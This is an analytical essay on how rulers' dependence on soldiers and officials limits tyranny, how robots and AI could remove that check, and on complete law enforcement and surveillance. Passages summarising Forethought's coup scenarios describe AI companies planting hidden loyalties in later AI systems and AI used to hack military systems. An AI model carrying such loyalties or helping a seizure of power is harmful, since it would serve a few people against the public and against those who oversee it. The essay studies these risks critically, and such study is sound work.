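In *On Violence*, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969) used "power" to mean people's ability to act together. Power in this sense belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group stays together. Violence depends on weapons and other implements, and up to a point it doesn't require many people. A robber with a knife can make one victim obey instantly, but a ruler can't personally threaten everybody, so even a tyrant needs helpers.

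Arendt used the distinction to explain how revolutions can succeed even though governments are always far better armed than rebels. That advantage lasts only while soldiers and police are willing to use their weapons. Once they refuse, the weapons may change hands, as happened within hours in the Hungarian revolution of 1956. During the French student revolt of 1968, President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see his generals. In Arendt's view, he went to ask for their support and made concessions to get it. He would have had no reason to go if he could simply have commanded them.

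Arendt wrote in 1969 that "no government exclusively based on the means of violence has ever existed". She thought only robot soldiers could change this, by letting one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. Earlier that year, *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969) had quoted a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". The forecast was wrong by at least half a century. Drones now do much of the killing in Ukraine, but both armies there still need hundreds of thousands of people.

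Arendt wrote that Gandhi's nonviolent strategy succeeded against the British but would have ended in massacre and submission against Stalin or Hitler. So a ruler's need for soldiers and officials restrains him only when they are unwilling to do what he wants.

### The price of loyalty

Rulers also have to reward their helpers with money or influence. In an essay of 1741, David Hume wrote that an Egyptian sultan might drive his subjects "like brute beasts", but had to lead his mamelukes, the soldiers who guarded him, "like men, by their opinion." The political scientist Milan Svolik quotes this in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (2012) to explain a problem every dictator faces. Police and secret agents can handle everyday dissent, but they can't stop an uprising of tens of thousands of people. Only the army can, and whatever enables it to crush the opposition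 also enables it to overthrow the dictator.

Tunisia's presidents kept their army small, poorly equipped and out of politics, so it didn't threaten them but had little to gain by saving them. When protests overwhelmed the police in January 2011, the army's chief of staff, Rachid Ammar, defied orders to help, according to Svolik, and President Ben Ali fled. In contrast, Cuban governments of the 1930s depended heavily on their army and had to give it almost anything it asked for. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the military budget and vetoed a bill to give the army a larger part in rural schooling. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez, and it did so because it feared a coup.

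Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, found that armies are most likely to intervene in politics when the threat of mass unrest is moderate. Rulers don't need the army when the threat is small, and they give in to the army's demands when it is large. When the threat is moderate, the two sides test each other's resolve, and sometimes one miscalculates. Secret police can also bargain with rulers. *Preventive Repression* (2018), by Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski, models security agents who use their position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense.

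They can also steal. In a model by Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers?*, a ruler gives his security chief a budget B. The chief spends S of it on protecting the regime and keeps the rest. The regime survives with probability αS, where α measures the chief's competence. If it falls, he loses a share γ of what he kept. He therefore chooses S to maximise

(B − S)(1 − γ + γαS),

and as long as the answer isn't negative, he spends

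S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ).

When B = 0.6 and α = 1, a chief who would lose 80 per cent of his gains if the regime fell spends 0.175 on security, which gives the regime a 17.5 per cent chance of surviving. A chief who would lose everything spends 0.3 and keeps the rest, because he has no reason to protect the regime unless he has something of his own to protect. Machines that kept nothing would spend the full 0.6, raising the chance of survival from 30 to 60 per cent. Automation would therefore strengthen a ruler even if no human agent would have refused an order. He would also no longer have to bargain with his army, which is one reason to expect rulers to want automation.

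### Ten units or one program

Suppose an order needs all ten human units to obey, and each refuses independently with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If the same program runs all ten units and refuses with probability 0.1, the chance is 90 per cent, because one decision determines what all ten do. On average, nine units obey in either case.

This depends on the order needing every unit. If any seven will do, the result can be the reverse.

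| Chance that a given unit refuses | Separate units, all ten needed | Separate units, any seven needed | One program runs all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 35% | 99% | 90% |
| 50 per cent | 0.1% | 17% | 50% |

When few soldiers object, a ruler who needs only seven units does slightly better with human soldiers than with the program, because he can work around the ones who object. When half object, he does much worse. So human soldiers are a good defence only against orders that a large share of them find repugnant.

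Real units also don't decide independently. Soldiers hear the same rumours and watch what the next company does. Arendt thought that obedience depends on opinion and on how many people share it, so it can collapse everywhere at once. Suppose that each unit refuses with probability 0.02 on nine days in ten, and with probability 0.82 on the remaining days, when the mood has turned. The average is still 0.1, but the chance that all ten obey on a given day rises from 35 to 74 per cent. If all the soldiers always made the same choice, they would be no more of an obstacle than the program.

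But the ruler usually can't choose the day the mood turns, and the order itself may turn it. He also has more ways to deal with a program. He can reword the order and resubmit it, as Peterson's autocrat does. If each attempt has an independent 90 per cent chance of success, at least one of two will succeed 99 per cent of the time. He may also be able to test in private whether the program will obey, whereas a general who asks his soldiers beforehand whether they would carry out a massacre risks a leak.

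Machines could differ from one another too. If five unrelated programs each ran two of the ten units, the chance that all ten obeyed would fall to 59 per cent. But programs trained on similar data would probably refuse similar orders, which would bring the figure closer to 90 per cent.

### Leipzig, October 1989

In the autumn of 1989, opponents of the East German government marched in Leipzig every Monday after prayers. On Sunday 8 October the country's leader, Erich Honecker, told regional party chiefs that further riots were "to be prevented from the start". Erich Mielke, who ran the secret police, the Stasi, put his whole staff on alert and told them to carry their pistols. By Monday people in Leipzig knew that hospitals had cleared wards and prepared extra blood, according to Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall*. It remains unclear whether there was a special order to shoot, according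 to Schneider's *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig (October 9, 1989)*.

The historian Hans-Hermann Hertle, in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*, puts the force at about 8,000 police, soldiers, Stasi men and factory militia. Another 5,000 party members and officials had instructions to argue with the demonstrators. If a march formed anyway, the police planned to split it, surround the smaller groups and arrest the ringleaders. Local activists handed out 30,000 leaflets asking both sides to avoid violence, according to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*.

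The police had expected up to 50,000 people, but more than 70,000 began moving along the ring road soon after 6.15 in the evening. At 6.35 the district police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, got the interior minister's agreement that the forces would only protect themselves. The acting party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, ordered them to act only if the marchers attacked. Hackenberg had also telephoned Egon Krenz, one of the national leaders, to ask whether to break up the march at the main station as planned. By the time Krenz called back, the march had passed the station. Honecker lost his post nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, as BBC News' *East Germany 1989* records.

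Nobody at the top openly disobeyed that evening. Straßenburg asked his minister for permission to hold back, and Hertle thinks the unexpected size of the crowd broke the authorities' will to act. There is better evidence of refusal in the lower ranks. Only one of the militia battalions called out arrived at full strength, and five companies had between 40 and 58 per cent of their men. The missing men had stayed at home or changed sides. Dragu and Gieczewski add that, the day before, local Stasi offices had ignored an order from Mielke to begin planned arrests.

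Soldiers can sometimes prevent a massacre without refusing an order, because a commander who doubts they will obey has good reason not to give it. A force of 8,000 machines might also have struggled to move 70,000 people off a ring road, but all the machines would have turned up, and their commanders would have had one less reason to hesitate.

### Beijing, four months earlier

Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, one of the strongest in China. In May 1989 he refused to lead it into Beijing to enforce martial law against student protesters. His refusal made little difference, because the army went without him. A military court later sent him to prison for five years.

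Crowds of residents blocked the first columns, and many soldiers turned back without shooting. The leadership then brought in troops from several parts of the country. On the night of 3 June these troops advanced towards Tiananmen Square, firing on people in the streets and killing at least several hundred.

Xu's superiors could replace him and had far more troops than they needed, so his refusal had no more effect than losing one unit from a system that has ten and needs only seven. Leipzig's commanders had fewer men and less time, and many of their men came from the same city as the marchers.

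Rulers know that soldiers hesitate to shoot their neighbours, so they recruit from groups close to them. In Syria the Assad family favoured Alawis, members of its own minority sect, for key security posts. Svolik argues that Alawi officers stayed loyal in 2011 because they feared that all Alawis would fall with the regime. Saddam Hussein staffed Iraq's security services largely from his home town, Tikrit. But a minority can supply only so many soldiers, and the ruler must keep them content. Robots would have no ties to anyone, and a ruler could make as many as he could afford.

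### Counting defections

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) examines 323 major campaigns of violent and nonviolent resistance from 1900 to 2006, comparing what each demanded with what it got. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent.

Part of Stephan and Chenoweth's explanation is that a regime's soldiers and civil servants are more willing to defect to an unarmed crowd, because it doesn't threaten their lives and because shooting it may have worse consequences for them later. Defecting here means no longer obeying orders and withdrawing support from the regime. Stephan and Chenoweth found in their 2011 follow-up book that defections by security forces raised a campaign's probability of success by 60 per cent, according to a review in E-International Relations.

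That figure probably overstates the effect of defections. Soldiers have reason to abandon a government that is about to fall, so some defections result from a campaign's success. People may also choose peaceful methods where they already expect the army to hold back. Comparing campaigns can't fully separate these possibilities, though Tunisia and Leipzig suggest that soldiers' reluctance sometimes decides the outcome.

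The advantage of unarmed protest may be shrinking as well. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010. Chenoweth thought this was partly because campaigns had become smaller and governments had learned how to divide them.

### If the state no longer needs people

Two publications from 2025 apply Arendt's worry to AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that states serve their people reasonably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

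The security forces tie a government to the public in two ways. Their members come from the population, so if a government harms that population too badly, its own forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Whole organisations and individual officers can also refuse particular orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both ties. AI may also help a state predict unrest and stop it early, so a crowd as large as Leipzig's might never gather.

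A well-meaning government could automate its police one department at a time because machines are cheaper, take no bribes and treat people more consistently, and crime might fall. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition with other states to push governments towards such automation. After many such steps, the state could ignore its citizens with few consequences for itself, even though nobody had planned this.

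Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how people could deliberately use AI to seize power. A head of state could insist that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. In one scenario, officials buy robots during a crisis and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders. The head of an AI company could also have its systems build a hidden loyalty to him into later systems, including ones the army buys. Or a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to hack military systems or design new weapons.

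Forethought says that all this would take AI far more capable than any that existed when it wrote. But a plotter wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene. Mature democracies rarely have coups now, partly because each soldier expects the others to stay loyal to the constitution, but a plotter with robots wouldn't need to change that expectation.

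The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that robots might follow orders that people would refuse, and that popularity may come to matter less to a state's military strength. One commenter replies that no number of robots can secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless their owner is willing to kill everyone nearby. Conquering a country is easier than getting its people to work, pay taxes and refrain from sabotaging the railways. Another commenter answers that the people's cooperation matters less if machines do the work.

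The reply to Arendt's worry is therefore strong as long as an economy runs on human labour. A ruler with robot soldiers would still need farmers, nurses and engineers, who could go on strike. If AI replaced most of them too, he could rule without their consent, and people would have to hope that he was unwilling to kill them.

### Ordinary men

Human soldiers have carried out appalling orders, often without being forced to. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of nearly 500 mostly middle-aged Germans from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them they were to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, in Poland. He offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. More dropped out or avoided shooting as the day went on, but the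 battalion killed some 1,500 people. Browning estimated that only 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to shoot got out of it.

Arendt thought the desire to submit to a strong man is at least as common as the desire for power. And even if some policemen refuse, the rest can still massacre unarmed villagers. Refusal seems to protect people best when soldiers see them as their own, and to protect despised minorities and foreigners much less. Machines that always obeyed would have left the victims at Józefów no worse off, and machines with a working rule against killing civilians would have saved them.

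The roboticist Ronald Arkin took this further in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), arguing that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot needn't shoot first to save itself, and it doesn't take revenge when comrades are killed. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by damaging their property unnecessarily. He proposed giving robots an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack the rules forbid.

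Arkin may be right about crimes that soldiers commit on their own initiative, which are common, but the argument from refusal is about crimes that a government orders. A robot army could commit fewer unordered crimes and still make ordered ones much easier, if the government that gives the orders also writes the robots' rules. Someone who accepts Arkin's evidence could therefore favour robots that can't fire on civilians and still oppose robots that fire on anyone the president names.

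### Refusing to defend a republic

Soldiers and officials can also refuse good orders. In March 1920 a mutinous brigade marched into Berlin to install a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. When the government asked the army to stop it, General Hans von Seeckt and most of his colleagues wouldn't send troops against fellow soldiers, so the ministers fled. Then civil servants in Berlin refused to carry out Kapp's instructions, the central bank refused to give him money, and millions of workers went on strike, which forced him to give up after four days.

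A ruler who needs many helpers gives them power, which they may use for themselves. When Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, tried to dismiss his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, in 1999, the army deposed Sharif. Egypt's generals abandoned President Mubarak in 2011, then proposed constitutional principles that would have given them sole control of their own budget. Hume's mamelukes are the extreme case, because they eventually took power in Egypt and ruled it for over 250 years.

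Still, good and bad refusals needn't be equally likely. An honest government usually has other support when its soldiers waver, as the German republic had from the strikers, but a ruler whom most people oppose has little. The risk also depends on who can refuse. A general who commands a whole army can use it to bargain or seize power, while ten thousand conscripts who won't shoot can stop a massacre but would find it hard to run a government. People who value refusal therefore have more reason to protect it among ordinary soldiers and clerks than among generals.

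### Building refusal into machines

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) designing AI agents that refuse to commit seriously illegal acts, even when the people they work for demand it. *Law-Following AI* contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their employer and indifferent to the law. O'Keefe and colleagues think the requirement matters most for agents that exercise government power.

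A law-following army would have refused Xu Qinxian's superiors only if Chinese law had forbidden what they wanted, and they had declared martial law first. Rulers can often change the law or choose the judges who interpret it. A human soldier can refuse to commit an atrocity even when it is legal. Forethought also asks what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about what the law is, or when it lacks the facts to judge.

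The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its AI system Claude describes how the company wants Claude to behave. It argues, much as Arendt did, that seizing power illegitimately has usually required the cooperation of many people, and that AI could remove this safeguard. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of those many hands and to refuse to help with such a seizure, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the person gaining it does so through a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. This approach covers cases that the law misses, but it relies much more on Claude's judgement and on the company that shaped it.

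If a ruler can retrain a machine that refuses his orders, he can remove the refusal, so the machine is no more a check on him than an adviser he can dismiss. After Xu's superiors dismissed him, they still needed another officer who was willing to go, whereas retraining a program changes every copy of it. Anthropic also asks Claude, in its constitution, not to undermine the company's legitimate efforts to correct or retrain it. The constitution doesn't cover some models that Anthropic trains for specialised uses.

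If someone other than the ruler controls a machine's training, its refusal to obey can check the ruler, but it also gives power to whoever controls the training. A government may not tolerate this for long, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over limits on military use suggests. Making the refusal impossible to remove would solve this problem but create a worse one, because nobody could correct a machine with a mistaken standard of legitimacy. The result would resemble the robot-enforced constitution in MacAskill's example of lock-in.

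Whether a machine would keep refusing improper orders depends partly on how many people would have to agree to change it. If retraining it takes 20 engineers, each of whom would independently refuse an improper request with probability 0.1, the chance that all 20 cooperate is 12 per cent. The engineers could then act as a check, as soldiers did before. That check could disappear too, since Forethought expects AI to take over much of the work of building AI. A law could require several separate bodies to approve any change and to publish it, which would restore some of the lost opportunities to refuse as long as the ruler couldn't ignore the law. Forethought also recommends that armies buy from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It accepts that a powerful leader might remove many such safeguards, but thinks that some would be beyond any one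 person's power to remove.

A government could also decide which forces to automate last. The pressure to automate comes mainly from foreign rivals, and riot police, prison guards and tax inspectors don't fight foreign armies. Keeping people in those jobs would be more expensive and less efficient, but it would weaken the country little in a war. The army is a harder case because it faces foreign rivals directly, and rulers also call on it when the police can't cope.

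## Laws that can be broken

Governments that rely on human police have never been able to enforce every law, because officers are expensive and sometimes refuse to carry out orders. People have always broken some traffic, tax and sex laws without anyone finding out. Cameras, databases and software now make it much cheaper to catch them. A state that could enforce all its laws completely would prevent many murders and frauds, but it would also completely enforce its worst laws.

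*Complete enforcement* of a law can mean that the state detects every breach, punishes every breach or makes breaches impossible. For example, cameras at every junction would detect every driver who went through a red light, though the police might not act on most of the pictures. A computer that posted a fine to each of those drivers would punish every breach. A device that braked every car at red lights would make breaches impossible.

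In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, the law professor Michael Rich (2013) uses the term *impossibility structure* for a government requirement to fit a device that prevents people from breaking a law. Ordinary criminal law forbids an act but leaves people able to commit it. An impossibility structure also applies to everybody, unlike a court order requiring a convicted drunk driver to install a breath-testing lock. In the 1970s, American regulators briefly required new cars to have a lock that stopped people from driving without a seat belt. Drivers complained of Big Brother, and Congress banned the requirement.

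Rich sees advantages in such devices. If nobody can commit a crime, it has no victims, nobody goes to prison for it, and the police have no reason to stop innocent people while looking for the culprit. But a driver with a dying passenger can't speed to the hospital, and if the device allows exceptions for emergencies, other drivers will abuse them. People who still manage to commit the crime will probably be the most determined offenders, and the police may no longer be looking for them.

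Rich concluded that prevention is acceptable for strict-liability offences, for which a court needn't consider what the offender knew or intended. For most other crimes, he thought it would threaten freedom of thought, according to Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*. That concern applies much more to drugs that suppress violent urges, which he also discusses, than to a brake.

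Jonathan Zittrain, another law professor, had pointed out in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008) that manufacturers can now change a product after selling it. In 2006 an American judge ordered the television company EchoStar, which had infringed a patent, to switch off the recording function in most of the infringing video recorders, including those already in customers' homes. An appeal court suspended the order. Zittrain accepted that few people would object to a design that prevented murder. But legislators often write laws badly or fail to foresee new cases, and he thought the difficulty of enforcing such laws gives people some protection until somebody corrects the laws.

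### Five hundred tickets in an hour

Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes an experiment in which Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and three colleagues at the US Military Academy asked 52 programmers to automate a speed limit. This looks like the easiest law to automate, since a car is either over the limit or it isn't. Each programmer got the speeds a car had recorded on an hour-long commute and the limits along the road. One group had to apply the letter of the law, while others received a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013).

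The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that when programmers wrote software to issue speeding tickets from a car's sensor readings, some programs issued no tickets and others issued one for every reading above the limit. Hills had pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set correctly. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) puts the possible total at over 500 tickets for a single trip, on a route with at most two police cars. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads where their own programs issued the tickets, all but one said no, and that one wanted a secret exemption for herself.

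Most of those 500 tickets came from a decision about counting. A programmer has to decide whether ten minutes of speeding is one offence or hundreds, unlike a police officer with a speed gun, who sees each car for only a few seconds. Legislators could settle the question in the statute, and they could also lower the fines. If the police catch one speeding driver in 200 and fine him £100, speeding costs drivers 50p a time on average, so a system that caught everyone could deter the average driver equally well with fines of 50p. The experiment is therefore good evidence against automating existing laws, but not against complete enforcement of laws that legislators have rewritten for it. Legislators may not rewrite them, because cities come to depend on the money from fines. Philadelphia's red-light cameras brought in $17 million in 2013.

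Hartzog and colleagues propose that a government that automates one stage of law enforcement should deliberately keep another stage slow and human. If cameras detect the offences, for example, a person should review them. In Modesto, California, police officer Steve Silva checked about 40 red-light cases each morning and rejected about a fifth, usually because the picture was unclear or he had another doubt. His review corrected the camera's mistakes but did not excuse people who had clearly run the light. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect a fault, so a tired reviewer may approve everything.

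Slowness has little value in itself, because a slow appeals office delays innocent people too. Ohm and Frankle, in *Desirable Inefficiency*, describe delays that engineers design for a particular purpose. An iPhone makes its user wait longer after each wrong passcode, which barely troubles the owner but defeats a thief trying thousands of codes. A law could similarly require a judge to approve each search of camera footage for a named person. Police looking for one kidnapper would wait a few minutes, while an official trying to identify everyone at a rally would need thousands of approvals.

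### How people discover that a law is bad

Rich and Hartzog both count the loss of useful law-breaking among the harms of complete enforcement. The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike made this point in a 2013 essay, asking how voters could have decided to legalise marijuana if nobody had ever been able to try it.

1. Some laws now in force are unjust, and nobody can reliably say which.
2. People sometimes discover that a law is unjust because others break it and they see what happens.
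3. Complete enforcement would prevent this.

A state that enforced every law completely would therefore keep some unjust laws longer. Past moral mistakes support the first premise, but the others need testing on actual laws.

Every American state banned sodomy until Illinois repealed its law in 1961. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's ban by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell, who cast the deciding vote, told one of his clerks that he had never met a homosexual. The clerk was gay and did not tell him. Over the next 17 years many more gay people came out to their families and colleagues, and in 2003 the Court reversed itself in *Lawrence v. Texas*. Because the police mostly left gay couples alone, they could live together long enough for their neighbours to get used to them. If the police had caught every couple, far fewer people would have taken the risk, and neighbours would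 have known those who did mainly as convicts.

But the Court could rule in 2003 only because the police had arrested two men, John Lawrence and Tyron Garner, in Lawrence's flat in Houston, so some enforcement helped to end the law. President Ulysses Grant claimed in his inaugural address of 1869 that strict enforcement is the most effective way to get a bad law repealed. He was probably right about laws that influential people break. If every driver got a ticket for going one mile an hour over the limit, legislators would hear about it within days. But strict enforcement probably doesn't have this effect when a law targets a small and despised group, whose members can be in prison for years without many voters objecting. Strict prevention creates no scandal, because nobody goes to prison.

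Frederick Douglass broke the law by escaping from slavery in Maryland in 1838, and his 1845 autobiography told northern readers what slavery was like. If the law had been completely enforced, slave-catchers would have returned him to his owner and he would not have written the book. His case fits the second and third premises well. But enforcement also won converts to abolitionism after Congress strengthened the fugitive slave law in 1850. In 1854 federal troops marched Anthony Burns, a fugitive, through Boston to a ship bound for Virginia, past a crowd of some 50,000. The textile merchant Amos Lawrence wrote that he and his friends had gone to bed as conservatives and woken up "stark mad Abolitionists".

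Congress repealed the fugitive slave laws in 1864, during a civil war and after most of the slave states had left, so the repeal was not due only to the people who broke them. Douglass's escape was worthwhile because it made him free, even if it changed nobody's mind. Incomplete enforcement reduces the harm a terrible law does while it lasts, whether or not anyone learns from it. This may be a better reason to leave such laws breakable than the argument that breaking them leads to reform.

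### Breaking the law in public

Martin Luther King wrote from jail in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963 that people who break an unjust law should do so openly and accept the penalty. This kind of *civil disobedience* can still work when every protester is caught, because the protesters want people to watch, and even when every protester is punished, since filling the jails was part of King's method. But it can't work if people are physically prevented from breaking the law. In February 1960 four black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and started a wave of similar protests. If the counter had been behind a gate that opened only for white customers, the students could not have sat there.

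A gay couple in 1960, or a farmer who hid runaway slaves, needed the authorities not to find out. Martin Luther King broke the law openly, so he needed only to be able to break it. Prevention stops both kinds of law-breaker. The moral-reform argument therefore counts against prevention more than against any other form of complete enforcement, although prevention is also the gentlest form.

Hartzog and colleagues add that people who can't break the law are not really law-abiding, because they never choose to obey. This may be true, but it's a poor reason to let anyone be robbed or killed, because the victim is harmed so that someone else can have that choice.

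### Drunk driving

The second premise fails for drunk driving, which contributes to about 12,000 deaths a year in the United States. People have broken the law against it many millions of times in full view of others, who have learned only that the law is right. Legislators may have set the alcohol limit too high or too low, but they can find that out without anyone breaking it. Utah cut its limit from 0.08 to 0.05 per cent at the end of 2018. A federal study found that its fatal crash rate was about 20 per cent lower in 2019 than in 2016, compared with a fall of about 6 per cent in the rest of the country.

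Making drunk driving impossible would therefore barely hinder moral reform. In 2021 Congress told regulators to require new cars to have technology that detects and stops drunk drivers, but the regulators missed their November 2024 deadline. The serious objections are practical. Americans make roughly 600 million car trips a day, so a device that wrongly stopped one sober driver in 10,000 would strand about 60,000 people daily. It could also stop a woman who has had three glasses of wine from driving away from an attacker.

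The moral-reform argument is therefore strong only where breaking the law harms nobody, or deprives people only of something they had no right to, and where the law-breakers have few other ways to be heard. If a government tried to identify those laws and enforce all the others completely, it would choose the wrong laws whenever it was wrong about which acts do harm. Slaveholders, for example, thought that a slave who escaped had robbed them, and many legislators sincerely believed that sodomy harmed society.

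Restricting the equipment is safer. A breath-testing lock in a car can enforce a law against drunk driving and very little else, so a government with mistaken views about sex could do little with it to impose them. A network of cameras that recognises faces can help to enforce almost any law, including future ones.

### Who gets let off

Lenient enforcement can be discriminatory. In Florida the fine for speeding rises sharply at 10 miles an hour over the limit, so officers often record a faster driver's speed as 9 over. Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello (2021) found in *A Few Bad Apples?* that minority drivers were less likely than white drivers to receive this leniency, and estimated that 42 per cent of officers discriminated. Hartzog and colleagues concede that keeping human discretion means keeping this problem, and cite the law professor Elizabeth Joh, who thinks automated traffic enforcement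 could greatly reduce it.

Automated enforcement does not guarantee equal treatment. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2022 that Chicago's traffic cameras had ticketed households in mostly Black and Hispanic postcodes at about twice the rate of those in white areas. Differences in the roads probably explain part of this, since everyone tends to drive faster on wide roads with few pedestrians.

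Weak enforcement can also harm the people a law exists to protect. In 1999 Jessica Gonzales repeatedly asked the police in Castle Rock, Colorado, to enforce a restraining order against her husband, who had taken their three daughters. The police did nothing, and the girls died that night. The Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that she had no constitutional right to have the order enforced. Congress made slave trading a capital crime in 1820, but the United States executed only one man for it, Nathaniel Gordon, in 1862.

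Selective enforcement can also help bad laws survive. If the police search poor teenagers for marijuana and leave law students alone, the people with the most influence over the law have little reason to change it. Legislators who want leniency can often do better by writing it into the law, with a higher threshold, a lower fine or a defence of necessity, so that everyone gets it. But they must first recognise that the law is too harsh, and the moral-reform argument starts from the fact that they often don't.

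### Cameras and protests

A state doesn't need complete enforcement to discourage protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues matched 9,267 reported incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost 3 million government contracts. In the quarter after an incident, local authorities bought significantly more facial recognition. Companies that won government contracts produced about 49 per cent more software products over the next two years.

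Beraja and colleagues found it harder to show that the cameras worked, because officials buy cameras where they expect trouble. They therefore compared how districts responded to weather that brings people onto the streets. Such weather led to less unrest in districts that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than in those that hadn't. This suggests that the technology suppressed protest, although the researchers couldn't estimate the effect directly. Their count of incidents also relies on news reports, which may become rarer where journalists are afraid.

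Moscow police have used facial recognition on metro passengers. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases in 2023 and found that cameras had played a part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police stopped some passengers because the system had recognised them from earlier demonstrations, even though they were not on their way to anything illegal.

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared the Russian system, called Sfera, with five others, including American number-plate readers, British police vans that scan faces and a Chinese policing platform. They found many of the same features that help authoritarian control in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected the features to differ greatly. The shared features included police use of data that officials had collected for other purposes, and human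 reviewers who didn't do their job. The failure of human review is a problem for Hartzog's proposal. But the comparison relies on public documents about six systems, so it can show how such systems might weaken protest, but not by how much.

Evidence from democracies mostly concerns what people read and say. A 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell by about 20 to 30 per cent after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. People were avoiding articles they had a legal right to read.

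Surveillance sometimes fails to make people obey a law even when the state can see nearly everything. A United Nations mission reported in March 2025 that Iran was using drones, facial recognition and a phone app to catch women who didn't cover their hair. By then many women in Tehran were going out bareheaded anyway, and the government had held back a harsher law for fear of unrest. Iran could detect far more breaches than it could easily punish, because so many people were breaking the law at once. A device that stopped unveiled women from opening a bank account or starting a car would remove that difficulty.

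### When one breach is too many

The best argument for complete enforcement comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this is mostly luck. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce. If physicists had found that anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, no government could have kept the ingredients off the market.

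His hypothesis also covers dangers from states and from ordinary economic activity, such as more severe global warming. The part relevant to policing is roughly as follows.

1. If research continues, somebody will probably discover a cheap way for one person or a small group to kill millions.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, had already tried to spread anthrax.
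3. Nobody can uninvent a technology, and no adequate defence may exist.
4. Only policing that stops practically every attempt would then save civilisation.

To illustrate the fourth premise, suppose that one person in 10 million would use such a weapon, which is 800 people in a world of 8 billion, and that each makes one attempt. If the police stop each attempt with probability 0.99, the chance of stopping all 800 is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.03 per cent. If they stop each with probability 0.999, the chance is 45 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, the police would have to stop each with probability 0.99987.

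Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that sends an encrypted feed to computers and, if the computers detect something suspicious, to human monitors. He estimated that this might cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He acknowledges that such a system could support a tyrant, and he neither recommends building it now nor claims to have shown that the hypothesis is true. But he thinks that anyone who rejects the system in all circumstances should consider what they would do after drawing the black ball. Because moral reform is impossible if everyone is dead, someone who values it has to answer this question.

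One answer is to control the materials instead of the people. If a weapon needs an ingredient that few companies sell, controlling that ingredient might cut the number of people able to try from 800 to 8. Police who stop 99 per cent of attempts would then have a 92 per cent chance of stopping them all. Companies that make DNA to order already check many requests against lists of dangerous organisms, which is close to one of Rich's impossibility structures and doesn't require watching people in their homes. But screening can miss threats. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, in a study led by Microsoft, reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed them. After the software's makers improved it, it caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Controlling materials would also be impractical in Bostrom's example of a weapon made from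 glass, metal and a battery, because none of these is rare.

Better defences would weaken the third premise. The programmer Vitalik Buterin argued in 2023 for speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as vaccines and cleaner indoor air. If ventilation slows the spread of a disease, an attack kills fewer people, so the police needn't stop every attempt. Such defences are promising against germs but much less so against bombs. They also take time to develop, and a sudden discovery might not leave enough.

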